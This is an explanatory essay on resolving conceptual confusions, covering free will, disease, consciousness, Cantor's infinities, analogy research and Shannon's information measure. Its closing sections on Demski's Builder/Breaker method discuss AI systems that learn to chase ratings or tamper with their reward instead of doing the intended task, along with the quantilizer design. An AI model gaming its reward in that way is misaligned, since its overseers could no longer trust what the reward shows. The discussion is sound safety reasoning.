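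*Solution to the free will homework problem* (2019), by a local group that tried the homework, describes an algorithm that answers yes to "Could I have eaten something different for breakfast today?" by searching for other possible histories. The group was much less sure that people's intuitions come from such a search. People also say that they could have gone to work in a clown suit, even though the idea never crossed their minds that morning, so a list of the options they considered can't fully explain the intuition. Perhaps they run a new search when someone asks.

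Yudkowsky's account explains why determinism seems to contradict the experience of choosing, but it doesn't settle when people are responsible for what they do. If a chess program loses its queen through a bad move, nobody thinks it deserves to suffer, even though it compared the alternatives. McCarthy says that praise and blame need further theory. He mentions a man with schizophrenia who kills a stranger because he believes the victim is a CIA agent. A court would find him not guilty by reason of insanity, though he may well have compared his options and picked the one he preferred. Some philosophers think that wrongdoers deserve punishment only if they could have done otherwise in a stronger sense than the chess program could. They can accept everything Yudkowsky says about choosing and still ask whether anybody has that stronger kind of control.

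### Is obesity a disease?

In some disputes, people care mainly about what to do. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander worked through an example in *Diseased thinking* (2010), about a fictional woman named Sandy who is severely obese. Her husband says she should stop eating like a pig and go to the gym. Her doctor says obesity is mostly genetic, and recommends a diet pill and a talk with a surgeon. The husband and the doctor seem to disagree about whether obesity is a disease.

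Alexander lists six things that people expect of a disease. It has a biological cause, willpower can't affect it, and most people don't have it. It is unpleasant, people either clearly have it or clearly don't, and doctors treat it with things like drugs or radiation. Cancer fits all six. Obesity arguably fits the ones about biology, unpleasantness and treatment, but it is hard to argue that it fits the rest. Alexander argues that once Sandy's family know this, there is no further fact for them to learn about whether obesity is "really" a disease, just as there was none about the blue egg with palladium in it.

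But calling an object a blegg doesn't affect how anyone treats it once it is in the right bin. The word "disease" affects who gets sympathy and who may seek treatment without shame. Alexander had talked to doctors who were uncomfortable suggesting stomach surgery even to patients who medically needed it, because they thought it wrong to treat a failing of character with medicine. This is why the argument goes on after everyone knows the facts. He therefore takes the two practical questions separately:

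- Should people condemn Sandy? Only if condemnation would make obesity rarer by enough to be worth the hurt it causes. Shouting at a cancer patient won't shrink the tumour, whereas shouting at a lazy man might get him out of bed.
- Should she have the pill or the operation? The usual reasons for caution apply, such as side effects, cost and dependence, but they are no weightier for obesity than for cancer.

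The second answer should satisfy almost anyone who wants Sandy to be well, and her husband could accept it and still think the weight is her own fault. The first depends on Alexander's assumption that nobody deserves blame as such and that blame is justified only by its results, a philosophy he admits most of the human race would reject. If the husband thinks that people deserve blame for what they freely do, Alexander has given his question an answer he rejects rather than dissolved it. But Alexander has separated a factual question, whether shaming people makes them thinner, from an ethical one about what blame is for, so he and the husband at least know where they disagree.

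The word "disease" may still be worth arguing about. Aftab (2021), in *On Disease Attribution and Medical Legitimacy*, holds that suffering and impairment exist whatever anyone wishes, but that people can debate whether to see them as disease without making a scientific or philosophical error. Alexander similarly says in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, a later reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, that declaring something a disease combines facts with values. If an insurer pays only for the treatment of diseases, someone has to decide which conditions count, and explaining how the word works isn't enough to settle that.

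### Where the method meets consciousness

Yudkowsky also suggests rewording "Why am I conscious?" as "Why do I think I'm conscious?" Several readers replied that this misses the point. One tried the exercise and answered "because I think I'm experiencing something", but could then add only that he actually was experiencing it.

Their objection goes back to the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, he calls some problems about the mind easy because it is clear what kind of explanation would solve them. Scientists need to find the mechanism, even if the details take a century or two. The hard problem is why any of these mechanisms comes with experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee. An account of why people *report* experiences would describe one more mechanism. According to the critics, it would not explain why there is any experience to report.

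In a mirage, a lake seems to be there when it isn't. But the critics argue that if a man seems to himself to be in agony, something already feels dreadful to him, and discovering that it only seems so would be no comfort. Yudkowsky's idea of "how an algorithm feels from inside" strengthens the objection, because it explains the argument about the tree by assuming that a brain running a certain process will feel a certain way. That assumption is reasonable when the subject is trees, but circular when the subject is why brains feel like anything.

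Illusionists have a reply. Frankish, in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, holds that phenomenal consciousness, the private inner feel that people attribute to their experiences, is an illusion, and that the task is to explain why it seems to exist. He doesn't deny that people have experiences; the illusion, according to Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, lies in the mysterious properties people attribute to them when they look inward. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) answers that critics who insist these properties are plainly there are assuming the point in dispute. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) also asks what could still justify believers' confidence in these properties if science had fully explained their intuitions without mentioning them.

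Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, calls the reworded question of why we think there is a hard problem the "meta-problem". *The Meta-Problem* (2018), a blog discussion of an early draft, notes that for sceptics, answering it is a natural piece of tidying up. But Chalmers wants people on all sides to work on it, and expects a solution to throw significant light on the hard problem. White (2020), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that it will. Realists and illusionists can each give a solution that suits their own view, and White argues that nobody can tell which is right without first solving the hard problem.

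Illusionists have the stronger argument about method, because "it just seems obvious" is also what people felt about the tree. But the leftover question about the tree looked empty because Albert and Barry agreed that there was nothing to know beyond the vibrations and the hearing. The two sides in the consciousness debate disagree about whether there is anything more to know. Nobody can yet describe step by step how a brain produces talk of a hard problem, so both sides are arguing about what such an explanation would show.

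### When dissolving is the right move

Since a full dissolution is hard work, it makes sense to look for an ordinary answer first. Dissolving becomes more promising when most of these are true:

- The people arguing agree about everything they expect to observe, and can't describe a discovery that would settle the matter.
- They agree about typical cases. Alexander remarks in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020) that controversies tend to lie where a model fails, since nobody challenges it on a typical case.
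- Someone can set out the steps by which people come to ask, and the same steps account for both sides.
- People can make the decision that seemed to depend on the answer without having it.

The method can also be used to avoid a question. Suppose a nurse asks whether she is underpaid, and her manager explains that people compare themselves with the best-paid colleague they know and forget the others. He may be right about how such feelings usually arise, but he could have given the same explanation to a nurse who really was underpaid, and the hospital's salary records would show whether she is. If he had traced her belief back as Yudkowsky did with his socks, he might have found that it came from her payslip and a colleague's.

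An explanation that applies only to the other side's belief deserves the same suspicion. The local group that tried the free-will homework acknowledged that it had modelled only the people who answer yes to the breakfast question, but someone who wants to win an argument may not mention such a limit. It is also a bad sign if the question disappears only for people who share a disputed premise. For example, the question of whether Sandy deserves blame disappears for Alexander because he accepts such a premise.

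Sometimes people have to decide anyway. Even if each of the two tenants could explain perfectly how the other came to her idea of a fair split, they would still have to decide how to divide the 1,500 they owe the landlord at the end of the month.

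## When can a confusion be resolved by borrowing other people's ideas?

The two tenants could at least consult economists about what makes a division fair. Soares claims that "deconfusion can be transferred between people", and gives his childhood confusion about infinity as an example. At ten, he asked how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty, he was no longer confused about this, because he had learned concepts that mathematicians had worked hard to produce.

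Soares doesn't explain those concepts, but they are simple enough to explain in full. They come mainly from Georg Cantor's work on infinite collections in the late nineteenth century.

### Eight plus infinity

A waiter can tell without counting that he has put out as many knives as forks if each knife lies next to a fork and no knives or forks are left over. Cantor applied the same test to infinite collections, treating two as the same size if their members can be paired with none left over in either.

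Each counting number *n* can be paired with *n* + 8, so 1 goes with 9, 2 with 10, and so on. Every counting number then has exactly one partner, and so does every number from 9 upwards, so the two collections have the same size. Adding the numbers from 1 to 8 to the second collection gives all the counting numbers. Mathematicians write the size of both collections as ℵ₀ (aleph-null), so 8 + ℵ₀ = ℵ₀.

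Subtraction is where the boy went wrong. If he takes three apples from a bowl of ten, seven remain, whichever three he takes. But suppose he starts with all the counting numbers and removes ℵ₀ of them:

- If he removes every number, nothing remains.
- If he removes the numbers from 9 upwards, eight remain.
- If he removes the even numbers, all the odd ones remain, and there are infinitely many of those.

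So ℵ₀ − ℵ₀ has no single value, and he can't subtract infinity from both sides to conclude that 8 equals 0.

Cantor's ordinal numbers, which describe order instead of size, give a different answer. An endless queue has a first person, a second, a third and so on. Mathematicians call this order ω (omega). If eight people push in at the front, everyone else moves back eight places, but the queue still has a first person, a second, a third and so on. So 8 + ω = ω. If the eight join behind the endless queue, each of them has infinitely many people ahead. Nobody in the original queue did, since even the millionth person had only 999,999 ahead. So ω + 8 is larger than ω, although by the pairing test both queues contain equally many people.

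With ordinals, one version of the boy's subtraction works. If ω + 8 = ω + *x*, then *x* must be 8, because removing the same endless queue from the front leaves only the people behind it. But he still can't get from 8 + ω = 0 + ω to 8 = 0. His word "infinity" covered at least two concepts with different rules, and he couldn't have found the right rule without first asking which concept he meant.

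### What makes an idea easy to pass on

Soares thinks ideas spread accurately once someone has formalized them. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and, as Soares tells it, reduced those pages to three lines. Archimedes had intuitions good enough for useful work in calculus, but many centuries passed before people could simply teach calculus to one another.

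The part about three lines is oversimplified. Maxwell's 1865 paper had twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside and others condensed into the familiar short form in the 1880s. This probably helps Soares's case, since even a formal theory needed more work before students could learn it easily. But formal notation isn't always necessary. The waiter's test uses no symbols, and a ten-year-old can use it to check that eight extra members make no difference. Faraday's readers had no similar procedure they could carry out without him.

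### A concept, a theory or a translation

Sometimes a single finished concept is enough to resolve a confusion. The boy could learn the pairing test in an afternoon, without any other set theory, and it would answer his first question.

If he goes on to ask whether some infinities are larger than others, or what infinity times infinity is, he needs a whole theory with rules for comparing and multiplying them, and he may not like its consequences. If pairing is the test of size, there are as many even numbers as counting numbers (pair *n* with 2*n*), although the even numbers seem to leave out half the counting numbers. Galileo noticed in 1638 that the square numbers pair off with the counting numbers in the same way, and concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" don't apply to infinite quantities. A student who borrows Cantor's theory has to accept pairing as a definition of size, which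 Galileo didn't do.

With a translation, people borrow from a field that has never studied their topic but has studied something with the same structure. A loose translation compares electric current to water in pipes. It helps a beginner see why a narrow section reduces the flow around a whole loop, but it fails if someone cuts the loop, because water pours out of a cut pipe while current in a cut wire stops. An exact translation links a weight bouncing on a spring to the charge in a simple circuit. The weight obeys *mx″* + *cx′* + *kx* = 0 and the charge obeys *Lq″* + *Rq′* + *q*/*C* = 0. Mass corresponds to inductance and friction to resistance, so a solution to one equation gives the solution to the other.

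### Four steps

Suppose a woman manages a walk-in clinic with one doctor. She says that the clinic has enough capacity, because the doctor has nothing to do for a tenth of the day. Later she says that it doesn't have enough, because patients wait an hour and a half. She could look for help in four steps:

1. State the structure of the confusion without the field's vocabulary. Without "patient", "doctor" or "capacity", she might say that jobs arrive at irregular times, that each takes an unpredictable time, and that one worker does them in turn while the rest wait.
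2. Search for that structure elsewhere. Supermarket checkouts have it, and so do telephone exchanges, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang began to analyse mathematically in 1909. The field is now called queueing theory.
3. Map part to part. Patients correspond to calls, the doctor to a telephone line, and the length of a consultation to the length of a call.
4. Check where the mapping breaks. Callers may hang up if the line is busy, but patients stay in the waiting room, so she needs a formula for customers who wait.

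In the simplest such formula, the average wait is *s* × *b*/(1 − *b*), where *s* is the average length of a consultation and *b* is the fraction of the time that the doctor is busy. If consultations take 10 minutes on average, patients wait about 10 minutes when the doctor is busy half the time, 40 minutes when he is busy 80 per cent of the time, and 90 minutes when he is busy 90 per cent of the time. Patients wait even though he is sometimes idle, because he can't use the idle minutes from a quiet spell to see patients during a rush.

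Both of her remarks were therefore true. She had sometimes used "capacity" to mean the doctor's total working time and sometimes to mean how soon he could see people. The formula assumes that patients arrive at random and that consultations vary a lot in length. If she started booking appointments, arrivals would be more even, and the formula would probably overstate the wait.

The second step is the difficult one, because a clinic doesn't look much like a telephone exchange. The first step is meant to make it easier. Psychologists have tested how often people manage the second step without help.

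### How often people notice a useful analogy

The standard test uses a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor can't operate on a stomach tumour and wants to destroy it with rays. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would affect neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that only the tumour receives the full dose. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants found this solution, and he had prompted both of them.

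Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off and small groups would not. The general divides his army and sends a small group down each road so that they all reach the fortress together. In one experiment, students could reread the story and were told it might give them some hints. About 76 per cent of them proposed the solution with several rays, compared with 8 per cent of students who had read no story.

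A third group read about a general who divides his army in the same way, but for a parade to impress a dictator. Only 49 per cent found the solution. So an example works better if its problem matches the reader's problem, even when the solution is described in almost the same words.

The most important result came from an experiment in which students memorized the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of recall. They then tried the tumour problem. When the experimenters mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved it. Without the hint, 3 of 15 did, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of those had used the story. Both groups had remembered the story equally well, so the students without a hint had the idea they needed but did not see that it was relevant.

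These groups were tiny, but later work supports the pattern. *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* (Bauernschmidt) replicated the benefit of a hint. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) gives typical rates for such experiments of about 10 per cent with no story, 30 per cent with a story but no hint, and 75 per cent after a hint. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) still describes people as good at applying an earlier case but prone to miss it in a new context.

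None of these students had an incoherent concept of a tumour, so the experiments test whether people can find an idea, not whether the idea then removes a confusion. But anyone confused about a topic starts without a hint. If the clinic manager describes her problem to an engineer and he says "That's a queue", he has given her one. Given these figures, asking people from other fields may help her more than thinking harder about what she already knows.

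### What similarity does

Whether people borrow a solution depends heavily on how similar the two problems are. Holyoak and Koh tested students whose psychology textbook explained the solution to the tumour problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students tried to work out how to mend a broken filament inside a sealed light bulb. A strong laser could fuse the filament but would break the glass, and a weak one would do neither. Without any hint, 81 per cent suggested using several weak lasers, compared with 10 per cent of students who had used other textbooks.

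Holyoak and Koh think the most likely reason for the difference is that a laser resembles an X-ray far more than an army does. They distinguish surface features, which have no effect on whether a solution works, from structural features, which do. Whether the target is a tumour or a fortress is only a surface difference, because each sits in the middle of something. But if the hospital had only one source of rays and could not add others, that difference would be structural, because the rays could not converge.

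In their account, each feature of a new problem activates memories that share it, and a memory comes to mind once enough features activate it. Surface features can therefore remind people of the wrong cases, which is a reason to strip out the field's vocabulary first. A search for "patients waiting" will mostly turn up other clinics, but a search for irregular jobs and one worker might turn up the telephone exchange.

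A comparison between two problems can leave out too much detail. One of Gick and Holyoak's participants took from a story only that the general had learned something new, and suggested that the doctor might too, which could be said of almost any problem. Keeping too much detail also causes trouble. The general's army corresponds to the doctor's rays, but the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would destroy healthy tissue. This mismatch disappears in a more abstract description, in which neither man can use his full force along one path. Gick and Holyoak suggest using the level of description at which the two cases correspond best.

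### What comparing two examples adds

Comparing examples is one way to find that level. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, first tried to get people to extract the principle from a single story. Asking people to summarize the story, or giving them the principle in words or as a diagram, didn't help much. People did better after reading two stories and describing what the stories had in common. The second story might be about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw their buckets of water at a blaze all at once.

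Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether comparing two stories helped students or whether just reading a second story was enough. The students in the table below all read two stories, then tried the tumour problem either immediately or after a break spent filling out an unrelated questionnaire.

| When they tried the problem | Compared the stories? | Solved it before a hint | Solved it in total |
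|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Yes | 47% | 68% |
| At once | No | 16% | 74% |
| After 30 minutes | Yes | 11% | 71% |
| After 30 minutes | No | 10% | 58% |
| After a week | Yes | 7% | 47% |
| After a week | No | 6% | 38% |

When students tried the problem immediately, comparing the stories tripled the number who saw the connection without a hint. It did not raise the total once those who needed a hint were included, so comparison seems to have helped people notice the analogy rather than apply it. The benefit disappeared after a half-hour delay and a change of task. Without a hint, students then did no better than would be expected of people who had not read the stories.

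Catrambone and Holyoak got people to notice the analogy a week later, in a new setting. They used three stories, asked detailed questions that drew attention to the relevant parts, and reworded the tumour problem slightly to emphasize a feature it shared with the stories. This is more useful to teachers, who already know what the lesson is meant to show, than to someone who is confused. He can't ask such questions or reword his problem in this way until he has some idea which parts are relevant. He can still compare two instances of his own trouble, such as a bad Monday at the clinic and a bad afternoon at the post office, and write down what they share.

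### How borrowing goes wrong

A borrowed idea can be worse than none. In another version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten students who read it suggested cutting or tunnelling through to the tumour, even though the problem ruled out an operation. Half of the students who read no story also suggested this, and many who proposed it thought it dubious, so the story may only have made an already tempting idea more tempting. One student saw that the tunnel was no use because an army can pass beneath mines, which lie near the surface, but healthy tissue surrounds the tumour on every side.

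Even the useful story led students to think of fewer other solutions. Those who had read it proposed 1.17 on average, compared with 2.12 for those who had read nothing. Only 2 per cent of them thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 28 per cent of the others. This does little harm if the analogy is right, but if it is wrong, the borrower may have stopped looking too early.

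Yudkowsky's essay *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008) contrasts asking what a thing resembles with asking how it works inside. The tunnel fails the second test, but the clinic manager's mapping passes it, because irregular arrivals cause waiting in a clinic just as they do at a telephone exchange. But someone who is confused about a thing often can't yet say how it works inside, and may have only a resemblance to start from. Gick and Holyoak point out that scientists founded major theories on analogies, such as the model of a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. A resemblance can help if someone then investigates what it suggests.

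Some students may lean on analogies because they understand little. According to *Justification of Analogy by Abstraction* (2009), the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues found that poor learners kept going back to earlier problems, read them at length and tried to map them onto the current one. They then did badly on new problems. Their poor results don't show that the analogies held them back, since weak students have more reason to look for help.

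Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, objected to careless borrowing from it. In an editorial, *The Bandwagon* (1956), he complained that researchers in fields from biology to economics were taking up the theory partly because it was fashionable. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but warned that borrowing a few exciting words would not be enough and that researchers would have to propose hypotheses and test them by experiment.

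A borrowed idea can mislead when it was designed for a different purpose. For example, Shannon's measure of information, entropy, gives the average unpredictability of a message in bits. Letters drawn at random have about 4.7 bits each, because all 26 are equally likely. Ordinary English has far less per letter, because readers can guess many of the letters from those before them. A headteacher who used entropy to choose the most informative textbook would therefore choose a book of random letters over one in English. Shannon designed the measure for sending messages efficiently, and a telephone company has to transmit random letters as accurately as a poem. The headteacher wants to know what pupils will learn, which entropy doesn't measure.

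People can also pick up the vocabulary without the idea, like the student who said "heat conduction" about the metal plate. A boy might learn to say that infinity minus infinity is undefined, and get full marks for it. If he then insists that there are only half as many even numbers as counting numbers, he has learned the sentence but not the pairing test. His teacher could ask him to write the numbers 1 to 10, put each number's double beside it, and say where he expects the even numbers to run out if he kept going.

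## How do you resolve a confusion from first principles?

The boy who was confused about infinity could learn from Cantor, who had to work most of it out for himself. When nobody has a suitable explanation, someone has to build one from ideas he already understands.

A first principle here is a claim that a person understands well enough to reason from. They can say what follows from it in a particular case and would notice if it failed there. It doesn't have to be certain or fundamental. A carpenter can rely on wood shrinking across the grain as it dries without knowing anything about its cells. The two tenants relied on the claim that identical rooms should cost the same.

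First principles that seem obvious sometimes hold only within limits. One of Euclid's "common notions" is that the whole is greater than the part. In Cantor's account, this fails for the counting numbers. There are no more counting numbers than even numbers, even though the even numbers are only a part of them. So it helps to write down one's principles and, if they lead to an absurd result, go through the list and ask which to abandon.

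### A procedure

The following steps combine advice from several people:

1. State the application.
2. Describe how a solution would behave, before looking for one.
3. Take the smallest case that still contains the difficulty.
4. Drop practical limits such as time and cost.
5. List the requirements that any acceptable account has to meet.
6. Propose an account.
7. Look for a counterexample.
8. Revise the account, or if necessary the requirements, and look for another counterexample.

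The second step comes from Alex Turner, an alignment researcher. He noticed that when a technical problem confused him, he often had no detailed idea of how he wanted a solution to behave. He could have recognized a solution if shown one, but he would spend hours adjusting his first ideas. He recommends backward chaining, which means starting from a description of the solution and working back to what could produce it. The description should cover how the solution responds to different inputs, and it shouldn't rely entirely on a vague word like "emergence".

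One problem he says he solved this way was to find a number between −1 and 1 that shows how unusual a new measurement is, given some earlier measurements from a bell curve. Suppose bags of flour at a packing plant weigh 1,000 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 10 grams. The score should be 0 for a bag of exactly 1,000 grams, approach 1 for very heavy bags and approach −1 for very light ones. It also shouldn't change if the plant starts weighing in ounces, so it can depend only on how many standard deviations the bag is above or below the average.

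One score that behaves like this is the share of bags that are closer to the average than the new bag is, with a minus sign if the new bag is lighter than average. A bag of 1,020 grams then scores about 0.95 and one of 990 grams about −0.68. Many other S-shaped curves also fit the description, so it doesn't determine the formula. But if the manager wants to know how many bags his staff will have to reweigh, the share is convenient, because about one bag in twenty will score above 0.95 or below −0.95 and be flagged.

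Turner's evidence is his own experience. He once thought about a problem for 15 minutes without getting anywhere, then described the solution he wanted and saw the answer immediately. He also reports having more profound technical insights in a month and a half than in the previous five years. But he partly credits his state of mind and body, and he was taking a deep learning course at the time, so it is hard to say how much the technique contributed.

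Shannon gave similar advice to his fellow engineers at Bell Labs in a 1952 talk, reprinted in The Creativity Post as *Claude Shannon's "Creative Thinking" Speech*. He told them to strip away the irrelevant details that surround almost every problem, and he thought two small jumps were much easier than one big one. The blog post *shannon 6 strategies* (2021) also lists working backwards from the conclusion, which is close to Turner's advice.

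You can simplify a problem too much. If the tenants considered two identical rooms, they would have nothing to disagree about, so their smallest useful case has rooms of different sizes. And if they dropped the limit on money, they wouldn't need to divide the rent. Dropping a limit helps when the limit makes a solution hard to carry out, but not when the limit is the reason for the problem.

### How much information is in a message?

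In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon asks how to measure the information that a source such as a telegraph office produces. The paper contains most of the steps above, but it presents finished results, so it doesn't show the order in which he had his ideas.

Shannon's application is reproducing at one place a message selected at another. The engineer has to build the system before knowing which message people will send, so it has to work for every message they might choose. Shannon therefore sets aside what the messages mean. He starts with small cases, such as made-up languages with three or five letters, before moving on to English. He also starts with noiseless channels, and lets the encoder collect any amount of text before sending anything.

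The simplest measure would be the number of possible messages. Shannon rejects it partly because he feels that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. If one card can have 1,000 patterns, two can have 1,000,000, which is 1,000 times as many. Logarithms fix this, because the logarithm of 1,000,000 is twice the logarithm of 1,000. Shannon credits this step to an earlier engineer, Ralph Hartley, so even this standard example of building from first principles borrows from earlier work. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A choice between eight equally likely messages contains 3 bits of information, because three yes-or-no answers can identify the message.

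Hartley's measure works badly when some messages are much likelier than others. Suppose a smoke alarm reports once a day and says "no fire" on 99 days out of 100. There are two possible messages, so the measure gives 1 bit a day, as much as for a fair coin, though anybody could guess nearly all of the alarm's reports. Shannon therefore wants a measure that depends on the probabilities, and he lists three requirements for it:

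- A tiny change in the probabilities should make only a tiny change in the measure.
- If all the options are equally likely, adding more of them should increase the measure.
- If someone makes a choice in two stages, the total should be the measure of the first stage plus the measure of the second, weighted by how often the second stage is needed.

He then proves that only one formula meets all three:

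*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The formula multiplies each option's probability *p* by its logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Any constant in front only sets the unit. For the smoke alarm, the formula gives about 0.08 bits a day.

Shannon illustrates the third requirement with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Suppose these are the chances that a café's next customer orders tea, coffee or cocoa. Calculated directly:

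*H* = 1/2 × 1 + 1/3 × 1.585 + 1/6 × 2.585 ≈ 1.46 bits

Suppose the customer chooses in two stages. She first decides whether to have tea, a fair choice with 1 bit of uncertainty. Half the time she doesn't want tea, and then she chooses coffee with probability 2/3 or cocoa with probability 1/3, which has about 0.918 bits. The total is 1 + 1/2 × 0.918, or about 1.46 bits again.

This requirement rules out some alternatives that look reasonable. For example, we could measure uncertainty by the chance that two customers order different drinks. This measure changes smoothly with the probabilities and rises with the number of equally likely drinks, so it meets the first two requirements. But for the café, it gives about 0.61 when calculated directly and about 0.72 when calculated in two stages.

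### Why no other formula works

Shannon's proof is short, and we can follow it with small numbers.

It starts with equally likely options. Choosing one of eight is the same as choosing between two options three times, so by the third requirement its measure must be three times that of a single choice between two. If we call a choice between two options 1 bit, a choice among eight is 3 bits.

A choice between three options is harder to measure in bits, because no power of 3 is also a power of 2. But ten three-way choices have 59,049 possible results, which is between 2¹⁵ (32,768) and 2¹⁶ (65,536). Since more options must mean more bits, the ten choices amount to between 15 and 16 bits, so each is between 1.5 and 1.6. With a hundred choices, the range narrows to between 1.58 and 1.59. As more choices are added, the only value that always stays within the range is log₂ 3, which is about 1.585.

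For unequal options, imagine that the café's customer rolls a die and orders tea on three of the faces, coffee on two and cocoa on one. The face is a choice between six equal options and is worth 2.585 bits. Someone who hears only the order still doesn't know the face:

- After tea, which happens half the time, three faces are possible, worth 1.585 bits.
- After coffee, which happens a third of the time, two are possible, worth 1 bit.
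- After cocoa, only one face is possible.

On average, about 1.126 bits remain, so the order itself must account for the other 2.585 − 1.126, or about 1.46 bits. The first requirement extends the result to probabilities that no die could reproduce exactly.

A critic could still ask why anyone should accept the third requirement. Shannon says that the theorem and its assumptions, including this one, are "in no way necessary for the present theory" and that he gives them mainly to make his definitions plausible. He thinks the real justification for the definitions is what follows from them.

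The most important consequence is a limit on speed. If a source produces *H* bits per symbol and a noiseless channel carries *C* bits per second, engineers can get as close as they like to sending *C*/*H* symbols per second, but can't exceed that rate. Suppose the café sends its orders down a wire that carries 1,000 binary digits per second. With two digits for each drink, it can send 500 orders per second. If it writes tea as 0, coffee as 10 and cocoa as 11, it needs only 1.5 digits per drink on average and can send about 667. By encoding many orders together, it can approach 685, the limit for any code.

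The three requirements led to a formula, but the theorem about speed showed that it was the right one for engineers. If some other quantity had set the limit on speed, the proof that *H* is unique would still have been correct, but engineers would have had little reason to use *H*.

### What the measure leaves out

With Shannon's measure, the café can tell a slow wire from a wasteful code. If it sends 500 orders per second, the code is wasteful, because the wire could carry nearly 685. The measure also distinguishes the length of a text from the information in it. Shannon estimates that the structure of English determines about half of what people write, even counting only patterns within about eight letters.

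But Shannon's measure doesn't take meaning into account, so it couldn't help the headteacher choose a textbook. The mathematician Warren Weaver explains in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that the measure concerns what a person could say more than what he does say. If the café's staff agreed that an order for cocoa meant "call the police", the measure would still give the same number for the order, as long as it remained equally likely.

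### Handles and languages

Shannon's formula is what Shimi calls a handle, an account of one confusing concept in clearer terms. Shimi says anyone with some practice can produce a formal definition. The hard part is arguing that it captures the concept, and that the same argument doesn't support a different definition equally well. Shannon's proof deals with rival definitions, and his theorem about speed shows that the formula captures what an engineer needs. Handles can be much less formal, and Shimi even counts stories as handles.

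If a person can't build a handle because one word is missing, he can make a smaller handle for that word first. If this keeps happening, he probably needs what Shimi calls a language, a whole set of basic terms. Shannon also supplied a language when he divided any communication system into a source, a transmitter, a channel, a receiver and a destination, which covers both a telegraph line and a television broadcast. An engineer needs something like these terms to ask whether the code or the wire is too slow, though they don't tell him how fast he can send drinks orders.

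Shimi calls a result of deconfusion a handle if people can apply it directly, and a language if they first have to use it to clarify something else. The same idea can be both. For example, a shopper comparing memory cards uses the bit directly, whereas Shannon used it to define the capacity of a channel.

### One person builds and another breaks

Step 7 is easy to do badly, because people who have just thought of an account would rather confirm it. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski (2022) gives this step to a separate role, the Breaker. The Builder proposes a plan, states its assumptions and argues that it will work, and the Breaker looks for a concrete case in which it fails. Demski took the roles from a research report on AI safety, but he notes that philosophers and other researchers have long worked in much the same way. He sees the two as partners, and one person can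 play both.

The Breaker can show that an assumption is implausible, or describe a case in which all the assumptions are true and the plan still fails. Suppose the café's owner wants good service and plans to pay a bonus to the waiter with the best customer ratings. As the Builder, she assumes that waiters want the bonus and that customers give honest ratings. Her brother, as the Breaker, imagines a waiter who hands out free cake. The customers honestly rate him highly, and the café loses money. She adds a rule against giving food away. Her brother then imagines a waiter who offers the rating form only to cheerful customers.

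Demski wants counterexamples that rule out as many similar plans as possible, so the brother should look for what his two cases have in common. In both, the waiter learns to get good ratings instead of giving good service, and the owner can't tell from the ratings alone which he has learned. Demski considers this problem very important for AI systems that learn from rewards. He also thinks outsiders misunderstand it, because they hear a prediction that such a system will tamper with its reward, when researchers claim only that rewards can't rule this out.

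The game also helps people decide which words to clarify. The owner's plan keeps failing because it's unclear what a "rating" covers, so she should first decide whether she wants to know about the food, the waiter or the whole evening. She doesn't need a theory of good service yet. Demski says the words that keep coming up in AI safety include "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs". He expects early rounds to be informal and later ones to become more formal, once a plan looks good enough to be worth the effort.

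He praises the quantilizer, a design for an AI system, for leaving a difficult word, "catastrophe", vague. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best-rated tenth of the actions a person might take, rather than always taking the action it rates highest. Suppose one in a million of the person's own choices would be catastrophic. Even if every catastrophic action is in the best-rated tenth, the quantilizer will pick one at most ten times in a million. This limit holds whatever "catastrophe" means, so the designers can leave the word undefined, though they still need some reason to believe that the person's choices are that safe.

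### Does the method exaggerate unlikely dangers?

In the comments on Demski's post, Turner objected that the method leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring only a tiny, contorted part of the solution space. He imagines training an AI system by rewarding it for approaching diamonds. The Breaker says the system may learn to pursue the reward instead of diamonds. Turner thinks people too often conclude that simple training won't work, when they could run experiments to find out which conditions lead to each result.

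Demski replied that the Builder can answer a counterexample by arguing that it is improbable, or by testing the assumption it exposes. Suppose a plan fails only if every coin in a set lands tails. With ten coins, this happens about once in a thousand tries, which might be too often if failure would be catastrophic. With billions of coins, the chance is small enough to ignore. He also compared the method to a search in which people return to plans they had set aside if they get stuck elsewhere.

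Turner then agreed that he had been criticizing the method as he remembered people using it rather than its ideal form. Demski's reply shows that the rules allow people to weigh probabilities, but not that people usually do. They could make it a habit by writing an estimated probability next to each counterexample. For example, the owner might estimate a one in five chance that any of her waiters would cheat within a month, and decide to try the ratings for that long before designing anything more complicated. This is harder when the danger lies in systems nobody has built yet, and Demski doubts that we can learn much about far more capable AI from experiments on today's systems.

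### Long chains of reasoning

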